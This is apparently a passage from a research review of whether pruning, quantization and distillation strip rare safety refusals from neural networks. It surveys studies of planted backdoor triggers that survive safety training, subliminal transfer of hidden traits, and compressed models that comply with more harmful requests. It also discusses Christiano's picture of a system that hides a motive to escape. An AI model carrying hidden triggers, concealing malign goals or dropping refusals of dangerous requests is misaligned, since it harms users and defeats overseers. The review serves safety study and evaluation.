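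The figures for light pruning need some caution. The test for each class has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would seem affected even if pruning did nothing unusual to them. Rounding the weights of trained networks to 16 bits left accuracy at 76.65 per cent but changed the usual label of 2,019 images. Perhaps 2,000 of the changes at any pruning level therefore involve borderline images whose label almost any disturbance would change. The counts at 70 and 90 per cent pruning are well above both baselines.

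Even the full network classified only 40 per cent of the affected images correctly, compared with 77 per cent of all test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to look at 1,230 affected and unaffected images without knowing which were which. The reviewers judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20 per cent of the affected images and 9 per cent of the others. Affected images were also more likely to show several objects (59 against 40 per cent) and to require a fine distinction, such as one kind of crab from another (44 against 9 per cent).

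Class rarity can't explain much of this, because ImageNet's classes have fairly similar numbers of training images. The pruned networks lost unusual, ambiguous and wrongly labelled pictures within classes. Hooker and colleagues do report that in CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, uncommon attributes were over-represented among the affected images. They concluded that large networks use much of their capacity to handle atypical cases. That fits the capacity argument, but some of what the pruned networks forgot, such as wrong labels, wasn't worth keeping.

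### Rare diseases

*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, using two sets of medical images with classes of very different sizes. One has 78,506 training chest X-rays, of which 44,625 show no disease and only 88 show air trapped in the middle of the chest. The other has photographs of eight kinds of skin lesion, the most common about 54 times as frequent as the rarest. The researchers pruned two types of network in four ways, removing up to 95 per cent of the weights, and did not adjust the training to favour rare diseases.

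With every method, pruning generally harmed performance more on rarer diseases. Their scores (average precision, which measures how well the network ranks true cases above others) tended to fall by a fifth at lighter pruning than the scores for common diseases did, and to have fallen further once 95 per cent of the weights were removed. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network develops many overlapping ways of recognising a common disease but only a few for a rare one, so removing weights is more likely to break its recognition of the rare one. They did not test that explanation.

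Some individual diseases departed from the trend. SNIP, a method that keeps the weights that matter most to the loss, occasionally improved the scores for some diseases at light and moderate pruning. Removing weights at random quickly damaged recognition of both common and rare diseases. Khalid and colleagues also checked whether the pruned networks still relied on the same parts of each image, and found no consistent difference between common and rare diseases. How well the networks preserved this reliance depended mostly on the pruning method.

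The comparison between methods is flawed because SNIP and GraSP pruned the network before it trained on medical images, while the other two methods pruned it afterwards with no further training. SNIP's better results may therefore be partly due to the network's chance to adapt. But performance fell more on rare diseases in both cases, so the pattern doesn't depend on whether the network could train after pruning.

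It is still not clear that competition for capacity made the network forget rare diseases. The network may have learned a disease with only 88 training images poorly in the first place, and a weakly learned disease would be the first to fail under any damage.

### Three causes of a missing feature

A trained network may lack a rare feature because it has too little capacity, because it saw too few examples, or because training ran for too few steps to learn the feature or used too much weight decay to keep it. The result looks the same in each case, and all of these causes affect rare features more than common ones.

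The quantization model treats capacity, data and training time as separate limits on what a network learns. If capacity is the limit, the number of skills learned is proportional to the number of parameters. If data is the limit, the network learns only the skills with $D p_k \geq \tau$, where *D* is the number of training examples, $p_k$ is the fraction of them that use skill *k*, and τ is the minimum number of examples needed to learn a skill. If training time is the limit, learning a skill takes a number of steps proportional to $1/p_k$. The last two limits do not depend on the size of the network. Michaud and colleagues isolated each limit in toy experiments, for example by supplying unlimited fresh data when they varied the width.

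For a feature that is missing for one reason only, four changes would give different results:

| Cause | Widen the network | Replace repeated examples with new ones, same frequency | Train longer on the same data | Reduce weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity | Feature appears | Still missing | Still missing | Still missing |
| Too few examples | Still missing | Feature appears | Still missing | Still missing |
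| Too few steps | Still missing | Still missing | Feature appears | Still missing |
| Too much weight decay | Still missing | Still missing | Still missing | Feature appears |

**Capacity.** Widening the network can be a misleading test of whether a rare feature is missing for lack of capacity. Michaud and colleagues note that in practice larger networks learn more efficiently from the same data, so a wider network might also make up for too few examples or training steps. A better test keeps the width the same and removes some of the common skills the network has to learn, without changing the rare examples or how often the network trains on them. If the rare feature then appears, and longer training with the common skills in place would not have produced it, the feature was competing with those skills for capacity. None of the pruning studies ran this test.

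A network that has seen too few examples of a feature may get its training cases right and fail on new ones, whereas a network without room for the feature should do badly on both. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to test for this difference. The researchers built sets of small images in which 60 per cent of the examples were typical, 20 per cent were unusual or appeared only once where typical ones appeared twice, and 20 per cent had random labels. With ordinary training, the network gave low probabilities both to the correct labels of the unusual images and to the random labels, and by the end the two groups were indistinguishable.

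The researchers then varied the images during training by flipping and cropping them, which gives the network something like new examples. The unusual images rose in the ranking and most of the mislabelled ones stayed at the bottom. In one ten-class version, they varied all the images for three rounds and then only the 20 per cent the network was least sure of, which raised test accuracy from 61 to 83 per cent. The network was the same size throughout, so a lack of capacity had not kept its accuracy low. The common images appeared only twice as often as the rare ones, but the method would work for larger differences. It also identifies examples that no amount of data would help with, such as many of the wrong labels in Hooker and colleagues' study.

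The number-naming experiment by Minniti and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their training set had only 300 numbers and gave the network little evidence about numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002. A ten-layer network named 62 per cent of such numbers correctly. Another ten-layer network reached 89 per cent when the researchers also trained it to match the intermediate steps of a network built from a hand-written number-naming program, so the first network had enough capacity to do better but lacked the information.

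**Training time.** How long a rare skill takes to learn depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified model of two competing skills. With plain gradient descent, the time needed to learn the rare skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. With a rule that uses only the sign of each change, the network learns the rare skill quickly once it has learned the common one, and the rare skill takes about twice as long in total as the common one, however rare it is. Adam, a widely used optimiser, falls between the two. The paper also reports training a real two-layer network with Adam on two parity tasks. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, although it was ten times less frequent.

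Michaud and colleagues saw the loss on each of their subtasks stay flat for a while and then drop, so a rare skill that has made no visible progress may be about to appear. To tell whether a network will learn a skill later or lacks the capacity for it, one has to continue training well past the point where the average loss levels off, and track the loss on the rare cases separately.

**Weight decay.** Weight decay can remove a feature from a network that has plenty of room. Take a linear network that stores a feature with a vector of squared length *s*, reads it back with the same vector, and gives the feature a dimension to itself. Let *q* be the average loss from ignoring the feature and γ the strength of the decay, which adds a penalty of γ times the squared length. The total is

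$$q(1-s)^2 + \gamma s, \qquad \text{smallest at } s = \max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\gamma}{2q}\right)$$

So the feature vanishes if its loss weight is below γ/2, however wide the network is. With γ = 0.0002, a feature with a loss weight of 0.001 keeps 90 per cent of its strength, while one with a loss weight of 0.0001 or less disappears. The exact cut-off depends on the optimiser and the rest of the network. The toy networks of Liu, Liu and Gore in the last section similarly lost their rare features under strong weight decay. Training the same network again with less decay and nothing else changed would test whether decay is the cause.

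### Testing a language model

None of these studies varied the size of a language model and the frequency of a fact independently. Michaud and colleagues compared models of different sizes trained on the same text, and had to estimate how often the models used each skill. Researchers could vary the two independently by inventing facts, such as the birthplaces of imaginary people, adding them to the training text at chosen frequencies, and training models of several sizes on several amounts of text.

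The two main explanations predict different results. If capacity is the limit, the cut-off frequency should rise by a factor of about 12 each time the model shrinks to a tenth of its size, and adding text with the same mixture of facts should not change the cut-off. If the number of examples is the limit, models of every size should need about the same number of mentions to learn a fact, and ten times as much text should let them learn facts that are ten times rarer.

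## Can a rare behaviour survive without loss weight of its own?

The worked examples so far gave each behaviour its own feature, so only a rare behaviour's own small loss weight kept it in the network. But a network can also build a behaviour from features that it needs for common inputs. A feature's loss weight is the total amount by which it reduces the loss across every kind of input that uses it, and a one-in-a-million request may use only features that ordinary requests also use.

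The refusal from the earlier example saved 4.5 nats on one prompt in a million, so its loss weight was 0.0000045, an eleventh of the bibliography skill's. But the refusal has several parts, and some are useful more often. Suppose that noticing when somebody could get hurt also improves answers to ordinary questions about medicines and ladders, saving 0.02 nats on 1 prompt in 200. That gives it a loss weight of 0.0001, twice the bibliography skill's, and the student keeps it even if the transfer set contains no dangerous requests. The student also needs to know how to decline politely, because it gets many harmless requests that it can't fulfil. Only the link between noticing danger and declining is rare. The link's loss weight is still just 0.0000045, but what the student keeps depends on the loss saved per unit of capacity, so it would keep the link if the link took up less than an eleventh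 of the capacity that the bibliography skill does.

### The digit the student never saw

This objection comes from an experiment in which Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the transfer set before distilling a large digit-recognition network into a smaller one. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 3s in the test set. When they changed only the student's bias for the class 3, raising it by 3.5, it recognised 996 of them, or 98.6 per cent.

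The transfer set contained no 3s, but the student still had an output for 3. The teacher gave every 2, 5 and 8 some probability of being a 3, and the loss pushed the student to match it. This works only at a high temperature, which makes such tiny probabilities large enough to matter. The main digit experiment used a temperature of 20. At that temperature, if a 2 had a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3, the probability of 3 rises to half the probability of 2. If it had a one-in-a-billion chance, the probability of 3 rises to a little over a third of the probability of 2. From tens of thousands of such differences, the student learns which strokes make a picture look like a 3, so it can recognise a real 3, which has all of them.

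Hinton and colleagues showed that at very high temperatures, distillation amounts to matching the teacher's raw score for every class on every picture, once the scores are centred on zero. So the features for recognising 3s lowered the loss on every input, even though none of the inputs were 3s.

In another experiment, a student trained on a transfer set of only 7s and 8s got 47.3 per cent of the test images wrong. Lowering its biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6 cut this to 13.2 per cent, although it had never seen the other eight digits.

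### What the bias means for a rare refusal

The bias for 3 was probably too low because 3 is never the right answer in the transfer set, so no example penalises a low value. A shortfall of 3.5 divides the odds of answering "3" by about 33. With the same shortfall in its bias for refusing, a student would refuse 75 per cent of the time where its teacher refuses 99 per cent, and 21 per cent of the time where its teacher refuses 90 per cent. Such a student could recognise danger as well as its teacher and still comply with many dangerous requests, especially the less obvious ones.

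Correcting the bias is easy, but it takes examples of the missing case. Hinton and colleagues chose a correction of 3.5 because it gave the fewest errors on the test set, where one image in ten was a 3. It also raised errors on other digits from 73 to 95. From these figures, if 3s had made up less than about 2 per cent of the test set, the full correction would have caused more errors than it removed. Dangerous requests are far rarer than that, so a developer who tuned the refusal bias for the best average on ordinary traffic would leave it too low. The developer needs a separate set of dangerous requests and must decide how many needless refusals to accept.

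The analogy with language models is imperfect. With only ten classes, the output for 3 always received a noticeable share of the probability at high temperature. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and if developers distil at a temperature of 1 or on sampled text, the teacher's tiny probability of refusing an ordinary prompt hardly affects the loss. Hinton and colleagues also did not report the omitted-digit test for their 30-unit student. That student did best at moderate temperatures, possibly because they let it ignore the signal that taught the larger student about 3s.

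### Facts with nothing in common

A 3 shares its strokes with other digits, but Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, studied facts with no shared structure. They gave random points one of three random labels, trained a teacher to memorise them all, and trained students on 60 per cent of the points. Students trained on the bare labels got about 30 per cent of the remaining points right, roughly chance, while students trained on the teacher's soft probabilities got about 50 per cent right. In some other experiments, students recovered every memorised fact left out of their training.

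A rare behaviour can survive without shared features. With enough soft labels at a high temperature, the student has so much information about the teacher's function that it reproduces the function everywhere, including on inputs it has never seen. In an experiment with arithmetic, the effect was strong at a temperature of 10, and at 0.1 the student's performance didn't depend on the teacher. But the students had the same capacity as their teachers, and a student too small to reproduce the whole function can't recover all of it this way. The result shows that the teacher's outputs contain the information, but it doesn't show that a small student will store it.

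Ordinary distillation also transfers less than these experiments might suggest. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained more than 4,000 networks and compared students with networks trained without a teacher. Students often agreed with their teachers only slightly more than the other networks did, and raising the temperature reduced the agreement. Where agreement clearly rose, it rose most on the teacher's mistakes. This doesn't contradict the omitted-digit experiment, because these students also trained on correct labels and the researchers measured agreement on ordinary test inputs. But it is a reason not to assume that a student inherits everything its teacher knows.

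A student network can also easily forget knowledge that has no loss weight. In *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026), a student picked up its teacher's knowledge of a domain missing from the transfer set, then forgot part of that knowledge while learning from a second teacher.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. The researchers give a teacher model a hidden instruction saying that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. They keep only the answers made up entirely of numbers and train a student on them. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, it often names the owl. The researchers call this subliminal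 learning. The training data contain nothing about animals, so the preference has no loss weight of its own.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights, which Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, summarise. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step, Δ. On any input, its output changes by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that trains to match the new output takes a step proportional to $J^{\top}J\Delta$, and

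$$\Delta \cdot (J^{\top}J\Delta) = |J\Delta|^2 \geq 0$$

So the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. Since Δ lowered the loss on the teacher's own task, a small step by the student also lowers it or leaves it unchanged. If the two networks start from different weights, their *J* matrices differ and the product can be negative.

The same thing happens in digit classification. The teacher has spare outputs that are not used in its training on digits, and the student learns to match only those. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a student trained on three spare outputs classified more than half of the test digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent by chance. The theorem covers a single step, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports that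 the student's steps stayed weakly aligned with the teacher's task throughout training.

Researchers disagree about whether the student and teacher must start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, unless similar training data happen to produce the same internal structures, because the student has to link a shift in the outputs to the same trait that caused it. Brockers and colleagues found that, in their digit networks, the student's hidden layers could start from different random weights, and the student could even have a different architecture, as long as its output layers matched the teacher's. But the student failed when its first hidden layer was too narrow, which is the case that matters for compression. They have not tested whether matching output layers are enough in language models.

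A small student can't start from its large teacher's weights, because their weight matrices have different shapes. Subliminal learning is also unreliable when the two models do share a start. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), an instructed teacher passed on a simple preference in only one of four models, and more complex ideas such as "AI is superior to humans" did not transfer. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf et al., 2026) traced most of the effect to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written something different, and found that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

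Feng and colleagues found that limiting how much training can change the student makes the effect stronger. After unrestricted training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, the student named the cat 3 per cent of the time. When training could change each weight matrix in only one direction, it did so 87 per cent of the time. They suggest that such limits favour simple solutions, and that a general liking for cats fits the data more simply than many small adjustments do. If so, a broad tendency could survive such limits better than a narrow rule. But they limited how much the model could change without making it smaller, so the result may not apply to small students.

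The best evidence that a small student can inherit a safety-related tendency comes from *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026). They made two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, one that tended to accept a risk of harm to people in management decisions and one that tended to avoid it. Both versions answered the same science questions, and Tang and Yen trained each student on one version's correct answers. The students had 7 to 8 billion parameters and came from other model families or an older generation. The two student models with the largest effects avoided harm 28 and 23 percentage points more often when taught by the harm-avoiding teacher than when taught by the harm-accepting one. Leaving out the roughly 2 per cent of tokens at which the teachers would have diverged reduced these gaps to 20 and 10 points. A second pair of teachers, from another family, had weaker and less consistent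 effects.

The students did not differ consistently in their refusals of harmful requests. This is little evidence on whether refusals can pass through unrelated data, because the two teachers did not differ significantly in their refusals either. The students inherited a tendency that affects many decisions, rather than a response to a rare request.

### Planted triggers

If rare features are easily lost, rare harmful features should be too. An attacker can train a network to behave normally except when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd string of letters. Researchers can use such triggers to test a rare behaviour they have defined exactly.

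Pruning can remove planted triggers that rely on separate neurons from ordinary behaviour. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) removed the neurons that were least active on ordinary inputs from networks that recognise faces, speech and traffic signs. This greatly weakened all three planted triggers and eliminated one of them, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Pruning alone failed when the trigger relied on the same neurons as ordinary behaviour, but brief retraining on clean data after pruning weakened or removed the trigger in that case. Pruning would presumably also remove a rare safety behaviour that relied on separate neurons.

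*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether a rare refusal survives, because the planted behaviour was a refusal. The teachers refused almost every prompt that contained the trigger. The students trained on data with no triggered prompts. When they learned from the teacher's sampled text, they refused at most 3 per cent of triggered prompts. When they learned from its full probabilities on ordinary instructions, much more of the behaviour transferred, at least for a trigger made of words common in the transfer set. Students the same size as their teachers refused 69 and 85.5 per cent of triggered prompts, and smaller students refused 19 and 56.5 per cent. Two pairs of models are limited evidence, but the smaller student inherited less in both.

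*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which students did not pick up rare triggers unless the transfer set contained them. In the paper's own experiments, 150 of the 3,000 transfer prompts contained the trigger, and the students learned which inputs to refuse mostly from those prompts, not from the teacher. Gemma teachers refused wherever the trigger appeared, but their students refused only when it came at the end of a prompt, where the transfer set had put it. If ordinary refusals work the same way, a student that sees a few refusals in training may separate safe from dangerous requests differently than its teacher does.

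Results for the smallest student, which has half a billion parameters, hint at competition for capacity. It refused about 10 per cent of prompts with the trigger at the end when trained on human-written answers, and 62 per cent when trained on the teacher's answers. The two training sets had the same triggered examples and differed only in the 2,850 ordinary answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the teacher's style is easier to fit, which may leave more capacity for the few triggered examples.

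Sumit and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), in which planted triggers survived safety training and persisted most in the largest models. This fits the capacity argument. If the trigger never appears in safety training, the loss does not push the network to unlearn the response to it. A large model presumably has enough room to keep that response, while a small one is more likely to overwrite it with new behaviour. A feature with no loss weight disappears only if something else takes its capacity, weight decay shrinks it, or engineers train a new network that never learns it.

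### Can a neglected part of a network be dangerous?

In 2018 Christiano argued that a model becomes intelligent only by doing well on its training inputs, so a part of it that training never or very rarely exercises cannot be intelligent. He reasoned that a malign failure needs intelligence, so it must reuse machinery that runs on ordinary inputs, but under different conditions. He concluded that people might be able to detect malign tendencies by examining a model on its ordinary training data.

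If he is right, rare malign behaviours and rare cautious ones both rely on skills that ordinary inputs also use, plus a small part of their own that activates those skills. Compression could remove that small part from either kind of behaviour, and the model would then go on helping as usual. This makes the model safer if it has lost its trigger for sabotage, but if it has lost its trigger for caution, it helps with the dangerous request.

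But what counts as "very rarely" depends on the amount of training. A feature that appears on one token in a million appears ten million times in ten trillion tokens, which may well be enough for the network to learn to handle it competently. Sumit and colleagues cite a finding by Souly and colleagues that whether a trigger is successfully planted depends more on the number of examples than on their share of the data.

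A malign motive need not be rare either. Christiano imagined aliens who train people to solve mathematical problems. The people work faithfully, but perhaps only because they believe they will die otherwise, and they would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape. Their motive is active on every problem, even though chances to escape are rare. Compressing a system like this would probably preserve the motive, because it helps to produce the good answers. If the system recognises a chance to escape using its ordinary understanding of the world, compression would preserve that ability too. Compression is therefore more likely to remove a planted trigger than a bad goal that the model pursues all the time.

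### Which parts does a behaviour share?

We can divide a rare behaviour into recognising the case, producing the response, and linking the two so that the case triggers the response. For each part, the question is whether the network would do worse on common inputs without it.

| Behaviour | Recognising the case | Producing the response | Link | Result in the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the omitted 3 | Shared: strokes of other digits | Shared: the output for 3 has a target on every picture | Partly private: the bias | Mostly kept, and almost fully after correction |
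| Planted refusal, rare string | Private | Shared | Private | Lost if the transfer set has no examples |
| Planted refusal, several common words | Words shared, combination private | Shared | Private | Lost through text, partly kept through probabilities |
| Tendency to avoid harm | Shared | Shared | Shared | Often inherited |
| Refusing a rare dangerous request | Probably shared in part | Shared | Possibly private | Depends on the link |

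The entries for the dangerous request are guesses, but a developer can check them in the teacher before distilling. If disabling the neurons or directions that carry one part raises the loss on common inputs, those inputs depend on that part and the student is likely to keep it. If the loss doesn't change, the part is private to the dangerous request and needs examples in the transfer set.

After distilling, the developer can test the same parts in the student. Asking it directly which requests are dangerous tests recognition, and stating the danger in the request tests whether it can still refuse. To test the link between the two, the developer can raise the score of the tokens that open a refusal, as Hinton and colleagues raised the bias for 3, and look for a setting at which the student refuses dangerous requests and still answers ordinary ones. If such a setting exists, the student has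 kept the distinction and only its threshold is wrong. If none exists but the student can identify dangerous requests when asked, it has lost the link. If it can't identify them either, it has lost recognition, and raising the score further will only make it refuse more requests of every kind.

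## Does safety behaviour go first when language models are distilled or compressed?

The capacity argument makes two testable predictions about language models. Shrinking a model should weaken its refusals of dangerous requests more than its ordinary skills, and a smaller student should lose more refusals than a larger one. Many studies from 2025 and 2026 address the first prediction, but very few address the second.

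Most studies of distilled or compressed models measure safety by giving the model a fixed list of harmful requests and having a classifier or a second language model label each reply. The share of harmful replies is the model's rate of harmful compliance. A model that refuses everything would score zero, so some studies also count refusals of harmless requests.

### Distillation on harmless tasks

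*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* used students that were chat models and already refused most harmful requests. It distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama into a 3-billion one, a 9-billion Gemma into a 2-billion one, and a 7-billion Qwen into a 3-billion one. The training data was a standard set of about 15,000 everyday instructions, and the loss weighted the teacher's probabilities and the reference answers equally. The paper trained each student once on plain text and once in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The main tests all used the chat template.

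HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are lists of harmful requests. The usefulness score, out of 100, is the overlap between a student's answers and reference answers to ordinary instructions.

| Student | Measure | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HarmBench compliance | 12% | 30% | 40% |
| Llama | SORRY-Bench compliance | 27% | 27% | 31% |
| Llama | Usefulness | 19.8 | 24.8 | 29.0 |
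| Gemma | HarmBench compliance | 12% | 14% | 20% |
| Gemma | SORRY-Bench compliance | 16% | 19% | 51% |
| Gemma | Usefulness | 22.4 | 23.6 | 30.2 |
| Qwen | HarmBench compliance | 18% | 18% | 31% |
| Qwen | SORRY-Bench compliance | 36% | 35% | 41% |
| Qwen | Usefulness | 22.5 | 24.0 | 29.0 |

Every student became more useful, but with the chat template every student also became more likely to help with harmful requests. A developer who checked only usefulness would have missed the second change.

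The chat-trained students evidently did not have to give up so many refusals to make room for their extra usefulness. When the researchers put half of the examples in each format, a Llama student of the same size scored 28.6 for usefulness, almost as high as with the chat template alone, and complied with 23 per cent of HarmBench requests instead of 40.

The formats that the teacher and student read also mattered. When only one of the two used the chat template, the Llama student complied with 11 or 13 per cent of HarmBench requests, about the same as before distillation. When both read plain text, it complied with 30 per cent. The researchers conclude that the student's format matters most, but I think their numbers better fit the explanation that the damage is greatest when both models read the same format.

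Training on plain text seemed to preserve safety partly because the students were tested in the chat template. In that format, the share of SORRY-Bench requests they complied with changed by only −1 to +3 percentage points after distillation, but it rose by 13 to 21 points when they were tested in plain text.

Chat-template training also rotated the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average hidden state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. The direction's cosine similarity to the original, where 1 means unchanged, fell to between 0.53 and 0.75, but stayed at 0.97 or above after plain-text training. In the chat-trained Gemma, harmful and harmless prompts were less than half as far apart along this direction as before. These students seem to have lost some of their ability to tell dangerous requests from safe ones, as well as their tendency to refuse.

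In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to imitate a medical model, Meditron-7B, using 25,000 of Meditron's answers to harmless medical questions. On 50 harmful medical requests, Meditron gave unsafe replies to 66 per cent, and Llama to 46 per cent before the training and 86 per cent after it. On 5,000 machine-written harmful requests, the rates were 49, 48 and 65 per cent, in the same order.

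Jahan and Sun conclude that skill passes to the student through harmless data but alignment does not. However, their teacher answered 66 per cent of harmful requests unsafely, so it had little alignment to pass on. By another measure, the teacher gave a substantive answer to only 14 per cent of the same requests, so at least one of the two figures doesn't measure harmful compliance. The student also didn't copy the teacher closely. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, its answers to harmless questions scored 0.42 against the teacher's, while the untrained Llama's scored 0.50.

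The student was also slightly larger than the teacher, so it had no less capacity. Most of what it lost was Llama's own caution, and training on more harmless answers seems to have removed more of it. A student trained on 5,000 answers responded unsafely to 76 per cent of the 50 requests, and one trained on 10,000 responded unsafely to 86 per cent.

A student can also become less safe by copying an unsafe teacher. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), unsafe behaviours passed to student agents through data that the researchers had filtered. In one setting, the rate of unsafe behaviour rose by 34 percentage points, while the student's scores on three ordinary benchmarks stayed within three points of the baseline.

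### Distilling the refusals themselves

If distilled models lose safety behaviour because the transfer set contains no dangerous requests, adding them should help. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller models entirely on replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They tested the smaller models on a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts, including some in two languages missing from the training set. o1-mini itself complied harmfully with 3.1 per cent of the test prompts.

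| Student | Harmful compliance before | After, all replies | After, simple refusals only | Maths score before | Maths score after, all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70% | 63% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 61% | 53% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92% | 87% |

All three students complied more often after training on the replies of a safer model, although the rise for Llama was within the variation between training runs. Their maths also got worse, so the decline wasn't limited to safety.

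Zhang and colleagues suspected that o1-mini's replies had made the student models less safe. A judge model classed about a third of the replies as borderline, meaning that o1-mini had discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. A student trained on such replies may learn to discuss the subject without learning the judgement that kept the teacher's answer harmless. When the researchers trained only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been before training. Gemma still became less safe, but by a smaller amount. The filter also removed more than 40 per cent of the training examples, so part of the gain may come from shorter training.

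Low loss weight can't explain the initial failure, because every prompt in the transfer set was harmful. Network size can't explain it either, because each student did better with different data at the same size.

Training a student to match the teacher's full probabilities doesn't reliably preserve safety. Zhang and colleagues cite another study in which this damaged students' safety about 50% more than training on the teacher's text. But in the planted-trigger experiments of the last section, it passed on more of the teacher's refusals than text did. The teacher doesn't need to be large. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher passed safe behaviour to a 3-billion-parameter Llama through training on safety prompts and ordinary instructions together.

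### Quantization

Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The model isn't retrained, so its skills don't compete for capacity. If quantization harms refusals more than other skills, refusals must be more fragile.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared six models of up to about 7 billion parameters with 45 compressed versions of them. In nine versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten percentage points while text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. The falls ranged from 12 to 68 points, with the largest in a 1-billion-parameter Llama whose quality score rose by 8.

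Seven of these nine versions came from two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Q4_K_M, a third method that uses roughly four bits, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in every model, according to the judge model, whereas AWQ changed it by up to 57. So the number of bits alone doesn't determine how much safety is lost. Versions with five to eight bits also stayed within 3 points. Kadadekar still advises against treating Q4_K_M as safe by default, because one of its six versions failed the other safety checks.

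Kadadekar also measured the refusal direction in the AWQ and GPTQ versions. Its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 in all of them, including those that had almost stopped refusing. Chat-template distillation, by contrast, had changed the direction. The quantized models seem closer to a student that still detects danger but no longer links it to refusal. Their remaining refusals also began in more varied ways, with less reliance on fixed opening phrases.

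One researcher did the audit, and AI judges labelled the replies. A second judge relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 90 per cent of them. Each of the nine versions stayed in the same category under the second judge's labels.

*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) also reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model refused less often after 4-bit quantization. But *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites Hong and colleagues' finding that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness, and notes that compression can accidentally strengthen a model's tendency to refuse.

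### Pruning

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, answer most directly whether safety behaviour is lost first. They removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, and measured six abilities before and after. The table shows how much of each ability remained, after correcting for chance scores.

| Model | Function calling | Maths | Structured output | Knowledge | Safety | Following instructions |
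|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0% | 7% | 6% | −5% | 39% | 43% |
| Qwen | 0% | 0% | 4% | 24% | 37% | 20% |
| SmolLM2 | 5% | 6% | 21% | 68% | 29% | 33% |
| OLMo | 4% | 2% | 49% | 9% | 64% | 66% |

Function calling (writing a correctly formed command for another program) and maths almost disappeared. On average, safety was the second most robust of the six abilities. The safety score is the average of the refusal rate on 100 unsafe prompts and the answer rate on 100 harmless ones.

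The order in which abilities declined partly reflects how strict the tests are. A small error can make a function call or a final answer wrong, while a reply counted as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases. Safety still declined sharply, though less than other abilities. The models refused 66 to 97 per cent of the unsafe prompts before pruning and 29 to 51 per cent afterwards.

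Dhoka and colleagues then briefly retrained each pruned model on answers written by its unpruned original, in effect distilling the full model into the pruned one. The original Qwen refused 97 per cent of unsafe prompts and 51 per cent of harmless ones. When safety examples made up a sixth of the training tokens, the pruned Qwen returned to this pattern and refused 59 per cent of harmless prompts. With a different mixture that contained no safety examples, it refused 50 per cent of unsafe prompts and 6 per cent of harmless ones.

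Both retrained models used the same pruned network and training budget, so the network had enough room for the refusals that the second model lacked. The averaged safety score barely reflected this difference. The model that refused only half of the unsafe prompts kept 99 per cent of the original model's score, and the cautious one kept 96 per cent.

*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* reports that removing 10 or 20 per cent of a model's weights also destabilised its refusals. The effect varied between models and did not grow smoothly with the amount of pruning. Refusal also depends on what is removed. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model refused 57 per cent of harmful requests when the pruning method protected the parts involved in refusal, 38 per cent with the standard version of the method, and 32 per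 cent with random pruning of the same proportion.

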